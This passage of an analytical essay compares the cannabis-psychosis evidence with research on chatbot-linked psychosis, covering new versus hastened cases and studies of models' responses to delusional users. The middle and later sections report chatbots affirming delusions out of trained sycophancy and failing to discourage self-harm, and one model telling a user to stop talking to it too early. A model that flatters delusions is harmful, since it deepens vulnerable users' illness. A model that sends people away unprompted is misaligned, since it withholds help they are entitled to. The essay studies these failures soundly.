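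Researchers have not always distinguished new cases from hastened ones. In *Should Burden of Disease Estimates Include Cannabis Use as a Risk Factor*, Degenhardt, Hall and colleagues (2009) contrast the view that heavy use causes psychoses that would not otherwise have occurred with the view that it precipitates psychosis in vulnerable people. They think the evidence favours the second view. But a vulnerable person might never have fallen ill without cannabis, so evidence that it mainly harms vulnerable people does not show that it only hastens cases that would have occurred anyway.

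### What each explanation predicts

New and hastened cases should leave different traces in a country's health records.

Suppose that 100 men exactly like the invented man turn 23 every year. Without chatbots, 60 of each year's group fall ill at 26, so doctors see 60 new patients a year. Then a chatbot that affirms delusions arrives, and from that year on, all 100 men in each group use it at 23 and fall ill. In each of the first three years, doctors see 160 new patients: 100 men aged 23, and 60 men aged 26 who were already past 23 when the chatbot arrived. In the fourth year the number falls to 100 and stays there, because the men who would have fallen ill at 26 already did so at 23.

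The permanent rise, from 60 to 100, consists of new cases, and the temporary rise on top of it comes from hastening. A researcher who stopped counting after three years would see 100 extra patients a year and overestimate the number of new cases by a factor of two and a half. If the exposure spreads slowly, as cannabis did, the temporary rise is lower but lasts for as long as use keeps growing, which makes it easy to mistake for a permanent one.

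The table sets out the main explanations for the link between cannabis and psychosis. More than one of them could be true.

| Explanation | Share of people who ever fall ill | Age at onset | Course of the illness | If people stop using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis causes new cases | Rises | Depends on the age of the new cases | No change | Fewer people ever fall ill |
| Cannabis hastens cases | No change | Falls | No change | Fewer cases for a few years, then a return to the old rate |
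| Cannabis worsens cases | No change | No change | More relapses, longer episodes | Patients who stop do better |
| People with early symptoms use cannabis to relieve them | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Something else causes both use and illness | No change | No change | No change | No change |

### The test in Australia

Degenhardt, Hall and Lynskey (2003) tested predictions of this kind in *Testing hypotheses about the relationship between cannabis use and psychosis*. They modelled how many cases of schizophrenia there should be in each of eight groups of Australians, born between 1940 and 1979, if cannabis caused the illness, if it precipitated it in vulnerable people, if it made existing illness worse, or if people with schizophrenia were simply more likely to become regular users.

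Cannabis use had risen steeply in Australia over 30 years, and people were starting younger, but the rate of new schizophrenia cases had not risen significantly. The three researchers concluded that cannabis did not appear to cause additional cases, but that it might precipitate the illness in vulnerable people and worsen it in those who already had it.

This is good evidence against cannabis having caused a large number of new cases. It is weaker evidence for hastening, which should lower the age at onset, because the Australian data on age showed no clear pattern. Precipitation remained plausible mainly because it predicted smaller changes, which were harder to rule out from the records.

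A modest number of new cases could have escaped notice in the same way. Degenhardt and colleagues cite an estimate implying that eliminating cannabis would reduce schizophrenia in the United Kingdom by about 8%, if the link is causal. Changes in how doctors diagnose psychosis, or a decline in another of its causes, can hide a change of that size. Di Gennaro and Colizzi (2023) add, in *Can we interrogate public databases to fill critical gaps in mental health*, that reliable figures on schizophrenia incidence are fairly recent and that most databases were not built to answer this question.

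### Heavier use, higher risk

Studies that follow individuals can detect smaller effects than national trends can. Degenhardt and colleagues describe the first important one, in which researchers asked 50,465 Swedish conscripts about their cannabis use at 18 and then tracked them in the country's psychiatric register for 15 years. Those who had tried cannabis were 2.4 times as likely to be diagnosed with schizophrenia as those who hadn't, and those who had used it more than 50 times were about six times as likely.

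Later work has mostly found a smaller effect in the same direction. Van der Steur and colleagues report that Marconi and colleagues combined 18 studies in 2016 and found that the odds of a psychotic disorder were 3.9 times as high among the heaviest users as among non-users.

The strength of the drug also seems to matter. In *The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence of psychotic disorder*, Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues (2019) compared 901 patients with a first episode of psychosis with 1,237 people from the same areas, at ten sites in Europe and one in Brazil. Compared with people who had never used cannabis, the odds of psychosis were 3.2 times as high for daily users and 4.8 times as high for daily users of high-potency cannabis (at least 10% THC, the main psychoactive ingredient). Places where more of the general population used cannabis daily also had more psychosis.

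The study may have overstated cannabis use among patients, because those who took part were on average three years younger than all the patients eligible at those sites, and younger people are more likely to use cannabis. The researchers avoided mentioning cannabis when recruiting, which makes it less likely that users came forward because of it.

Research published in 2026 supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle it. *Adolescent Cannabis Use and Risk of Psychotic, Bipolar, Depressive, and Anxiety Disorders* followed 463,396 Americans screened for cannabis use in clinics at ages 13 to 17, and found that psychotic disorders by age 26 were more common among those who had used it in the year before screening. *Changes in cannabis potency and cannabis-related psychiatric harms* used 23 years of Danish data. The average THC content of seized cannabis resin rose from 8.3% to 31.2% over that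 period, and psychoses that doctors attributed to cannabis became more common as potency rose. Because the study compared years rather than individuals, other changes in Denmark over that period could have contributed.

### Self-medication and shared causes

People in the early stages of psychosis might use cannabis to calm themselves. This would produce a link between use and illness even if cannabis had no effect on the illness.

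Several studies have tried to exclude this possibility by starting with people who had no symptoms. Dutch researchers followed members of the public for three years and found that cannabis use predicted psychotic symptoms even in people who had reported none at the start. In the Swedish data, the link held for illnesses that began more than five years after the conscripts answered the questions, which makes self-medication an unlikely explanation. Fergusson, Horwood and Ridder (2005), in *Tests of causal linkages between cannabis use and psychotic symptoms*, assessed young New Zealanders at 18, 21 and 25. Daily users had 1.6 to 1.8 times the rate of symptoms, and results from a model that allowed for effects in both directions suggested that use led to symptoms rather than the reverse.

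Results differ between studies. In another New Zealand group, cannabis use by age 15 predicted psychotic illness by 26, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for psychotic symptoms at age 11. There were few cases, so the study could have missed a real effect. An Australian study of 100 young people at very high risk of psychosis found no link between cannabis use and falling ill over the following year. If cannabis mainly triggered psychosis in people who were already close to it, the effect should have been easiest to see in this group, though the group was small and a year is a short time.

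Hall notes that patients who keep using cannabis after a diagnosis have more relapses and worse symptoms than those who stop. This is easier to explain if cannabis worsens psychosis than if patients were successfully treating themselves with it. But patients who are recovering may find it easier to stop, and Degenhardt and colleagues thought that the relapse studies had controlled poorly for such differences.

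Shared causes are harder to exclude than self-medication. Childhood abuse, for example, could lead someone both to smoke cannabis and to become psychotic. In Danish registers covering 6.9 million people, Hjorthøj and colleagues found that people with cannabis use disorder (a diagnosis for harmful or dependent use) developed schizophrenia at 30 times the rate of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for other psychiatric disorders, alcohol and other drug problems, and the parents' medical histories, the ratio fell to 2.3.

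Most of the raw association disappeared after adjustment, but some of what disappeared may have been a real effect of cannabis. The largest reduction came from adjusting for other psychiatric disorders, and some of those may be stages on the way from cannabis to schizophrenia. If cannabis first causes a brief psychosis and later schizophrenia, adjusting for the brief psychosis removes part of the effect being measured. The researchers think their estimate is too low for this reason, but it could also be too high because the registers had no data on tobacco.

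Tobacco is a serious complication because cannabis users smoke so much of it and some researchers believe that it contributes to schizophrenia. In Di Forti's study, 33% of patients had smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 13% of the others. When researchers in Bristol followed 1,756 adolescents, those who used cannabis frequently at 16 had 48% higher odds of psychotic experiences at 18. After the researchers allowed for tobacco, the increase was only about 20%, which was compatible with no effect. A later follow-up of the same group suggested that tobacco did not explain the link. Hall adds that allowing for tobacco may be a mistake if smoking cigarettes leads people to smoke cannabis.

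Genetic studies can avoid some of these problems. Certain genetic variants make people slightly more likely to use cannabis. Since people inherit them at conception, an unhappy childhood or an approaching illness can't have produced them. If cannabis causes psychosis, people with these variants should become psychotic slightly more often. Researchers can also test whether variants that raise the risk of psychosis lead to cannabis use. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, can produce wrong results if a variant affects psychosis by some route other than cannabis.

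van der Steur and colleagues review three such studies. One found a clear effect of cannabis on psychosis, with an odds ratio of 1.37. The other two found weak effects, of 1.04 and 1.10, and stronger evidence that a liability to psychosis leads people to use cannabis. Most genetic studies record only whether someone has ever used the drug, which would dilute an effect confined to daily users. Hall reports that Gillespie and Kendler, after reviewing several kinds of genetic evidence, concluded that shared genes account for part of the association and that cannabis makes a small causal contribution of its own.

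Genes could help explain why the share of schizophrenia linked to cannabis grew faster among Danish men than women, even if the population's genes didn't change. If cannabis became easier to buy, and young men took it up more readily, more of the men genetically prone to both cannabis use and schizophrenia would have become users. The share would then have grown without any effect of the drug. Hjorthøj and colleagues argue that genes are an unlikely explanation because a population's genes change too slowly, but this possibility weakens their argument.

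The evidence makes it likely that heavy cannabis use contributes to some psychoses, and that the simplest comparisons greatly overestimate how many. There is much less evidence about whether those people would have fallen ill later without it.

### Do users fall ill younger?

Van der Steur and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of cannabis and age at onset. In one from 2009, patients with a history of cannabis abuse or dependence had fallen ill 3.1 years earlier than the others, almost exactly the interval in the invented case. Large and colleagues had pooled many such comparisons by 2011 and also linked cannabis to earlier onset. La Cascia, Ferraro and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern across countries in a study of 1,149 patients in Europe and Brazil.

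Patients who used cannabis would become ill younger than patients who didn't even if the drug had no effect, so the three-year difference between them can't simply be read as three years of hastening. Cannabis users tend to be young. In the Ontario study discussed below, people treated for cannabis problems had an average age of 27.5, against 39.4 for everyone else. They were also 61% male, and men tend to develop schizophrenia earlier than women. In addition, someone who first becomes psychotic at 50 probably grew up when fewer people smoked cannabis.

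New cases could produce the same difference. If cannabis caused psychosis in some 20-year-olds who would otherwise have stayed well, the average age at onset among users would fall, even though nobody's illness had come early.

Comparisons among users can also mislead. In one study, patients who had started using cannabis by 15 fell ill at 27.0 on average, and those who had started later at 29.1. Part of that gap may come from the grouping itself, because someone who started at 25 and then became psychotic cannot have become psychotic at 20.

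The best remedy is to compare cannabis users with non-users of the same sex and birth year, and to follow both groups long enough to see whether the same share of non-users eventually develops psychosis. If so, cannabis hastened the illness, but if the share is still lower among non-users at age 60, some of the users' cases were new.

### What attributable shares leave out

Researchers often express the importance of a cause as an attributable share, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed. Hjorthøj and colleagues calculate it as

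share = *p* × (*R* − 1) / *R*

where *p* is the proportion of patients who had been exposed and *R* is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among the unexposed. If 20% of patients had used cannabis heavily and heavy use tripled the rate, the share would be 0.2 × 2/3, or about 13%. The Danish figures for 2021 were 15% among men and 4% among women. Di Forti and colleagues estimated that removing high-potency cannabis would prevent 12% of first episodes across their sites, 30% in London and 50% in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 27% to 66%.

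All of these estimates assume that the association is causal. They also don't separate new cases from hastened ones, as Degenhardt and colleagues point out. Someone who falls ill at 23 instead of 26 raises the rate among exposed 23-year-olds as much as someone who would otherwise never have fallen ill. All 100 men fell ill at 23 after exposure, and none would have fallen ill at that age without it. The formula therefore attributes all 100 cases to the chats, although 60 of the men would have fallen ill within three years anyway.

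Whether cannabis causes new cases or hastens them matters a great deal when measuring harm. The Global Burden of Disease project estimates how much healthy life the world loses to each illness and its causes. Its 2010 figures assumed that regular cannabis use brought schizophrenia forward and made patients spend more time acutely ill, but did not treat cannabis as a cause of new cases. On those assumptions, *The Global Epidemiology and Contribution of Cannabis Use and Dependence* attributes to cannabis 0.04% of the healthy life lost to schizophrenia worldwide.

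That is hundreds of times smaller than the shares of cases in Denmark or London. The comparison is not quite fair, since regular use is far less common in much of the world. But a large part of the difference comes from counting a few lost years per patient instead of a whole illness, as with the invented man's 1.7 and 20.5 years.

### Ontario after legalisation

Canada legalised non-medical cannabis in October 2018, after medical use had expanded and illegal shops had multiplied for several years. Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, studied 13.6 million residents of Ontario between 2006 and 2022. They counted people as exposed if they had needed emergency or hospital care for cannabis use in the previous three years.

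The share of new schizophrenia cases attributable to such use rose from 3.7% in the years before liberalisation to 10.3% after legalisation. The share rose steadily and did not speed up when the law changed. Yet the incidence of schizophrenia hardly changed, going from 53.5 to 53.3 cases per 100,000 people a year.

At face value, the attributable cases rose from 2.0 to 5.5 per 100,000. If all of them were new, and nothing else changed, incidence should have risen by 3.5 per 100,000. The extra cases may have been recorded under another diagnosis. Diagnoses of "psychosis not otherwise specified", meaning psychosis that does not clearly fit a particular disorder, rose by 20 per 100,000 over the same period. Myran and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less willing to diagnose schizophrenia in people who also have drug problems. It is equally possible that hospitals got better at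 recording cannabis use, or that cannabis has only a small effect.

The average age at onset fell from 38.8 to 36.4, but the changes by age group do not fit hastening. Incidence rose by 31% among women aged 19 to 24 and fell by 28% among women aged 45 to 65. Cannabis making older women ill in 2017 instead of 2020 does not explain the fall, because it accounted for under 2% of cases at their age. They belong to a different generation from the younger women, and something else must explain why fewer of them fell ill.

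Comparing generations at the same age avoids that confusion. *Increasing psychotic disorders by birth cohort* (2026), which Myran also led, makes this comparison for more than 12 million people in Ontario. The University of Ottawa reports that people born in the early 1990s were 74% more likely to have been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder by age 20 than people born in the late 1970s, and 37.5% more likely by age 30.

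The gap between the generations grew with age in percentage points, although it shrank relative to the older generation's rate, as hastening predicts. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *the incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts* (2026), 0.27% of the older generation had a diagnosis by 20 and 0.96% by 30. The younger generation's rate was higher by about 0.20 percentage points at 20 and 0.36 points at 30. About 0.07% of the older generation were diagnosed in each year of their twenties, so for hastening alone to explain a gap of 0.36 points, diagnoses would have to come about five years sooner across the whole generation.

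It is more likely that at least some of the additional patients would not otherwise have been diagnosed by middle age. The study did not test particular causes, so it doesn't show that cannabis is responsible, and Myran mentions better care and earlier diagnosis as possible explanations. Nobody will know whether the older generation catches up until both groups are well past 40.

### Amphetamine and short-lived psychosis

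The dispute about cannabis is mostly about lasting illness. The claim that drugs can produce short-lived psychotic symptoms is much less controversial. Amphetamine is the classic example, and by 1973 researchers had published an experiment that reproduced amphetamine psychosis. In double-blind experiments, THC also produced psychotic symptoms in volunteers, and larger doses produced more of them.

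Such experiments establish general causation, meaning that the drug can produce the symptoms. They can't show whether it causes schizophrenia, because nobody would give volunteers the drug for years. Bramness (2026), in *Cannabis and psychosis*, says that most psychoses brought on by cannabis clear up within days, and that it is still disputed whether the drug can cause a persistent one.

Some of these patients become chronically ill. *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence* cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which 34% of people with a cannabis-induced psychosis later developed schizophrenia, a higher proportion than for any other drug, including amphetamine. In Danish data, half of those who went on to schizophrenia did so within about three years. Cannabis may have caused the schizophrenia, or it may have triggered psychosis in people who would soon have developed schizophrenia anyway, and these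 numbers fit both explanations. It would be just as hard to tell which had happened if a chatbot user recovered within a week of stopping but developed schizophrenia two years later.

### How opinions about policy affect judgements about causation

Hall observes that people who want cannabis to remain illegal tend to conclude that it causes psychosis, while many who favour legalisation conclude that it does not. Both sides assume that a causal link would weaken the case for legalisation, and they read the evidence accordingly.

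Hall recommends stating the criteria for causation openly and applying them evenly. The tobacco industry used to demand a standard of proof that no evidence could have met. The opposite error is to accept weak evidence because it supports a welcome conclusion. In Hall's example, some writers sympathetic to cannabis noted that patients who use it have better social lives than patients who don't, and concluded that it helps them think.

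He also denies that the answer to the causal question determines the policy. Heavy drinking contributes to delirium tremens, a dangerous state of confusion and hallucinations, and hardly anyone thinks this justifies prohibiting alcohol. A government might legalise cannabis and still tax it by its THC content because it accepts that strong cannabis makes some people psychotic.

The same temptation exists with chatbots. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless will be inclined to see each psychosis as a new case, while an employee of one will be inclined to see an illness that was coming anyway. Neither needs to, because a company could accept that its product had made people ill and still have a good argument for selling it in a safer form, and a critic could accept that most of the cases were hastened and still want the product changed.

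### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Chatbots raise almost the same statistical problems. They have even more users than cannabis, and few of them become psychotic. Early symptoms may lead to heavy use, and loneliness or lost sleep may lead to both. Any effect could be large for a few vulnerable people but not show up in national figures, especially in the first few years, when hastened and new cases both raise incidence.

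Cannabis and chatbots are very different exposures. THC acts on known receptors in the brain, and a laboratory can measure how much of it a sample contains. Chatbots have no pharmacology and no agreed unit of dose. If researchers counted only hours or messages, they could not distinguish help with a spreadsheet from a conversation about the user's divine mission. They would have to measure what the replies contained, such as how often the chatbot affirmed a false belief.

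Those replies also depend on the user. A chatbot that tends to agree with people will affirm more delusions for a user who has more of them, so the illness increases exposure even if hours of use stay the same. Cannabis, by contrast, does not become stronger because of the smoker's delusions. A study could find a perfect correlation between affirming replies and severity of psychosis even if much of it arose because the psychosis caused the replies. It would need to establish, message by message, which came first. The records for doing so exist, whereas cannabis researchers have had to ask people what they remember smoking.

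Chatbots are easier to study than cannabis, mainly because a company can change its chatbot for everyone at once. It can also introduce safer replies for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two groups. No government could reduce the strength of all the cannabis in a country overnight, and no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign teenagers to smoke it.

The result could still be misread. Suppose the chatbot that all the 23-year-olds were using disappears. For the next three years no men fall ill, because the 23-year-olds stay well for now and the 26-year-olds who were going to fall ill have already done so. The company could claim that it had eliminated the problem. But in the fourth year, 60 men fall ill at 26, as they did before the chatbot existed. The lasting benefit is 40 fewer cases a year and three more years of health for each of the other 60 men.

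## What the evidence on chatbots shows

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have followed their users for 15 years, as researchers did with the Swedish conscripts who smoked cannabis. The evidence so far consists of a proposed mechanism, tests of how models respond to delusional messages, searches of hospital notes, and a few surveys. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, the reported cases can suggest how chatbots might do harm but can't establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. That judgement is fair, and the other evidence fills only some of the gaps.

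### How a conversation could strengthen a delusion

The best-known account of the mechanism is *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a person and a chatbot can fall into a loop similar to folie à deux, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

The pattern usually starts with ordinary chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who uses a chatbot for work or study, finds it helpful, and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects. Eventually they mention an odd idea, such as the invented man's suspicion that he is the chosen one.

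The chatbot tends to agree because its developers ask people to rate its replies, then adjust the model towards the replies that score well. People like to hear that they are right, so the training rewards agreement even when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. Users generally underestimate it, and the man takes the agreement as confirmation from a knowledgeable and impartial source.

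He grows more confident, and his next message is bolder. A chatbot's replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so its next reply starts from the bolder version of his belief. He is also spending his nights with the chatbot instead of with people who would tell him he was wrong. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be especially susceptible, because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence and are often lonely.

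A loop like this doesn't always run out of control. Suppose that each rise in the man's conviction is *r* times the previous one. If *r* is less than 1, the total rise is 1/(1 − *r*) times the first, which is twice the first if *r* is 0.5 and ten times if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, his conviction keeps growing until something interrupts the conversation. Because *r* would depend on both the user and the chatbot, a slightly more agreeable chatbot might make little difference to most people and a very large difference to a few. Real beliefs don't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how a product could be almost harmless on average and still dangerous to someone whose *r* is close to 1.

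Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other about a worrying incident at work. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoid. In 300 simulations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. So this model can keep such a loop going, at least when prompted in that direction, but a simulated user is weak evidence of how a person would respond.

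Nielsen and Osler think the comparison with folie à deux is more figurative than accurate. In the classic condition, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The loop can also start with the illness, which is a more serious difficulty for attributing harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. The mechanism is therefore compatible with new, hastened and worsened cases, and we can't infer from it which of them are common.

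### How models respond to delusional users

It is easier to test whether chatbots affirm delusions, and the answer varies greatly between models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm. They selected 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, and gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages. Another model then judged whether the reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion.

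GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 50.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1% and one version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%. In the original conversations, most of which were with GPT-4o, 86.2% of replies showed these behaviours. Companies have since released newer models.

The fairer comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same messages, where the rate fell from 50% to 16%, still a large improvement. The original chatbot's 86% is a poor baseline because Moore and colleagues chose those stretches for its bad behavior, so almost any second attempt would look better, including one by GPT-4o. The original chatbot may also have had memories of earlier chats, which the test left out. Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

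The chatbots' replies were worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies, and in 41.1% once the researchers included 350 earlier messages. After six weeks of nightly chats, the invented man's conversation would be far longer than that, so a company that tested its chatbot only on short exchanges would underestimate his risk.

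In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month, from a stressed and sleepless user who slowly becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the messages as a possible clinical problem on day 3 and told the user to stop talking to it. GPT-4o took until day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro until day 26. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did so.

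Models did not always act on a problem they recognized. Both versions of GPT-5.1 came to describe the user's state in clinical terms, but neither suggested taking a break from the chatbot. A model can also respond too early. Haiku responded on day 3, when the user had reported only mild oddities, and Sterna and colleagues describe that response as premature. A chatbot that sends away everyone who mentions a strange coincidence will protect some people but insult many more.

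A single test is a poor guide to which model is safest. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the four models that never recognized a problem in the 30-day script, but *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) had earlier ranked it first of eight. In that paper's 16 invented conversations of 12 turns each, it challenged delusions more than the other models did and suggested outside help most often. The 30-day test used only one conversation per model, so chance may explain part of the difference.

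All of these tests fix the user's messages in advance. The simulated user in the 30-day script becomes psychotic however good the replies are, and the people in the real logs were writing to a different chatbot. The tests therefore measure the strength of the exposure, as a lab test measures the THC in a cannabis sample. They are good evidence that many chatbots affirmed delusions, but they don't show how much the replies affected the people who read them.

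### What clinicians wrote down

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for words related to AI in the records of people who had received mental health care. The search covered notes written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept the records of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and read the notes.

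Of 215,712 patients, 73 remained, and chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something unremarkable, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 unremarkable users. A first episode is the start of the illness, whether a chatbot caused the illness or hastened it, so this difference doesn't show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Moreover, "first" means the first time someone sought psychiatric treatment for psychotic symptoms, which may be long after the symptoms began.

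Most of these patients were not previously healthy either. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode. Using the typology of catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object, the researchers counted 18 amplifiers, 6 objects and 3 catalysts, so at least 14 of the 17 first episodes were not catalyst cases. In the researchers' view, the chatbot usually made existing or emerging symptoms worse. This best fits cases where the chatbot worsened an illness, but the raters had only clinicians' notes, and a chatbot that strengthened faint early symptoms could also have turned them into an illness that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

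The Vanderbilt diagnoses provide a small test of Nielsen and Osler's suggestion that many AI-related cases might be brief psychoses, which start suddenly and clear up within weeks. Only 3 of the 28 patients had a diagnosis of brief psychotic disorder, while 7 had schizophrenia and 7 had bipolar disorder. Another 8 had unspecified psychosis, and some of these cases may yet turn out to be brief.

The timing of the cases is suggestive but weak evidence. Of the 28 interactions, 24 (86%) appear in notes written after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. Those months make up about 57% of the study period. But more people were using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of AI psychosis. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt's clinicians began the study because they had noticed more patients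 with AI-related delusions, so they were presumably already alert to such cases.

A Danish study has similar strengths and weaknesses. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of them. They found 126 patients whose notes contained one of these terms and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for 6 and eating disorders for 5.

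Such searches find only what a patient mentioned and a clinician wrote down. Just 0.2% of the Danish patients had a note mentioning a chatbot, although far more must have used one. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg and attributes part of the rise over time to greater awareness among staff. The searches also miss people who never sought treatment or who stayed well because a chatbot helped.

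They can also count too many cases. A note that a patient's delusions grew while he was using ChatGPT does not show that ChatGPT made them worse, because they might have grown anyway. Neither study compared heavy users with otherwise similar people who did not use chatbots, so neither can be used to estimate how many of the crises would have happened without chatbots.

### Who uses chatbots heavily

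Vulnerable people may simply use chatbots more. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They used a questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as suspicion or hearing odd sounds, and the distress these cause. After exclusions, 28% scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. Very few of this group will ever become psychotic, because the questionnaire is designed to identify people who should have a proper assessment.

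People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but 22% of those who had tried one used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the other users. They were also more likely to think of it as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Between 13% and 31% of them agreed with each of the survey's statements about delusion-like experiences involving AI.

We would see this pattern if vulnerability led to heavy use (reverse causation), if heavy use produced the symptoms, or if both were happening. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish these possibilities.

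The share of victims who appear to have been healthy beforehand depends heavily on where researchers look. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm from users and people close to them, and 32% mentioned a previous mental illness. At Vanderbilt, 86% of the patients with AI psychosis had been in outpatient treatment before. A hospital's mental health records contain many people with a psychiatric history. People who volunteer their stories may be those whom the crisis surprised, or they may leave out an earlier illness. Neither group shows what share of all affected users were previously well.

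### Why the prevalence figures can't be compared

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That would be about half a million people, based on the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had that July. The estimate includes people who were ill before they ever used a chatbot. Many people had psychosis or mania before chatbots existed, so OpenAI would expect to see many such users even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

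For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked 4,156 readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. They reported 77 cases. He assumed that each reader had about 150 relatives, colleagues and close friends, or 623,400 people in total, which gives about 1 case in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year, since chatbots had been popular for about a year.

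To check the method, he asked the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and their answers implied rates close to the true ones. This makes the assumption about 150 people more credible. But people can know a friend's name much more easily than they can know whether a chatbot has made that friend psychotic.

Alexander could classify 60 of the cases. In 19 the person already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder, in another 19 there were other risk factors, and in 16 the person had only picked up strange ideas. The other 6 had become fully psychotic without any known risk factor, and he used them to make a stricter estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. This information came from friends, who may not have known about a risk factor such as a brother with schizophrenia.

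| Estimate | Figure | Out of whom | Over what period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | ChatGPT's users that week | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients | 40 months | A note suggesting that chatbot use worsened a psychosis |
| Danish records | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | A note suggesting any psychiatric harm from a chatbot |
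| Astral Codex Ten, loose | 0.01% | People the readers knew, whether or not they used AI | About a year | A friend's impression of AI psychosis |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | 0.001% | The same people | About a year | The same, if fully psychotic and without known risk factors |

OpenAI's figure is a share of the public with symptoms, while the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients with a particular kind of note, so it is a coincidence that both are 0.07%. Bergson and colleagues make too much of a similar coincidence when they write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. They are also inconsistent about their denominator, describing the 0.013% first as a share of everyone receiving mental health care and later as a share of patients diagnosed with psychosis. If one in twenty of the 215,712 patients had such a diagnosis, for example, the share among patients with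 psychosis would be 0.26%.

Other definitions produce much larger numbers. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania with a report that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, a third of the respondents had met a case in which AI influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. Such cases could still be rare, since a clinician who sees hundreds of patients needs to have met only one to be counted.

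### Should there have been more cases?

Nielsen and Osler suppose that chatbots trigger or worsen problems that already exist. They argue that if chatbots could induce psychosis from nothing, we might expect far more clinical incidents than we see, because so many people use them.

This is a good argument against the idea that chatbots often make ordinary people psychotic, because hospitals would almost certainly have noticed if even one heavy user in a hundred became psychotic within a year. It is a much weaker argument against the idea that chatbots sometimes make ordinary people psychotic.

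In a generation of Ontarians who turned 30 long before ChatGPT, about 70 in every 100,000 received a first diagnosis of a psychotic disorder in each year of their twenties. If chatbots added 1 in 100,000, which is Alexander's strict estimate, the rate would rise to 71. Nobody would notice that change in national figures, because they vary by much more for reasons researchers still dispute. But an additional 1 in 100,000 among 700 million users would be 7,000 people a year.

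Some people would also become psychotic while using chatbots by coincidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that schizophrenia and related disorders usually begin in adolescence or early adulthood, when people also use AI most. At Ontario's rate, a million heavy users in their twenties would include about 700 people a year who became psychotic even if chatbots had no effect. With that many coincidences, a small number of real effects could go unnoticed, and newspapers could find many tragic cases to report even if there were no real effects.

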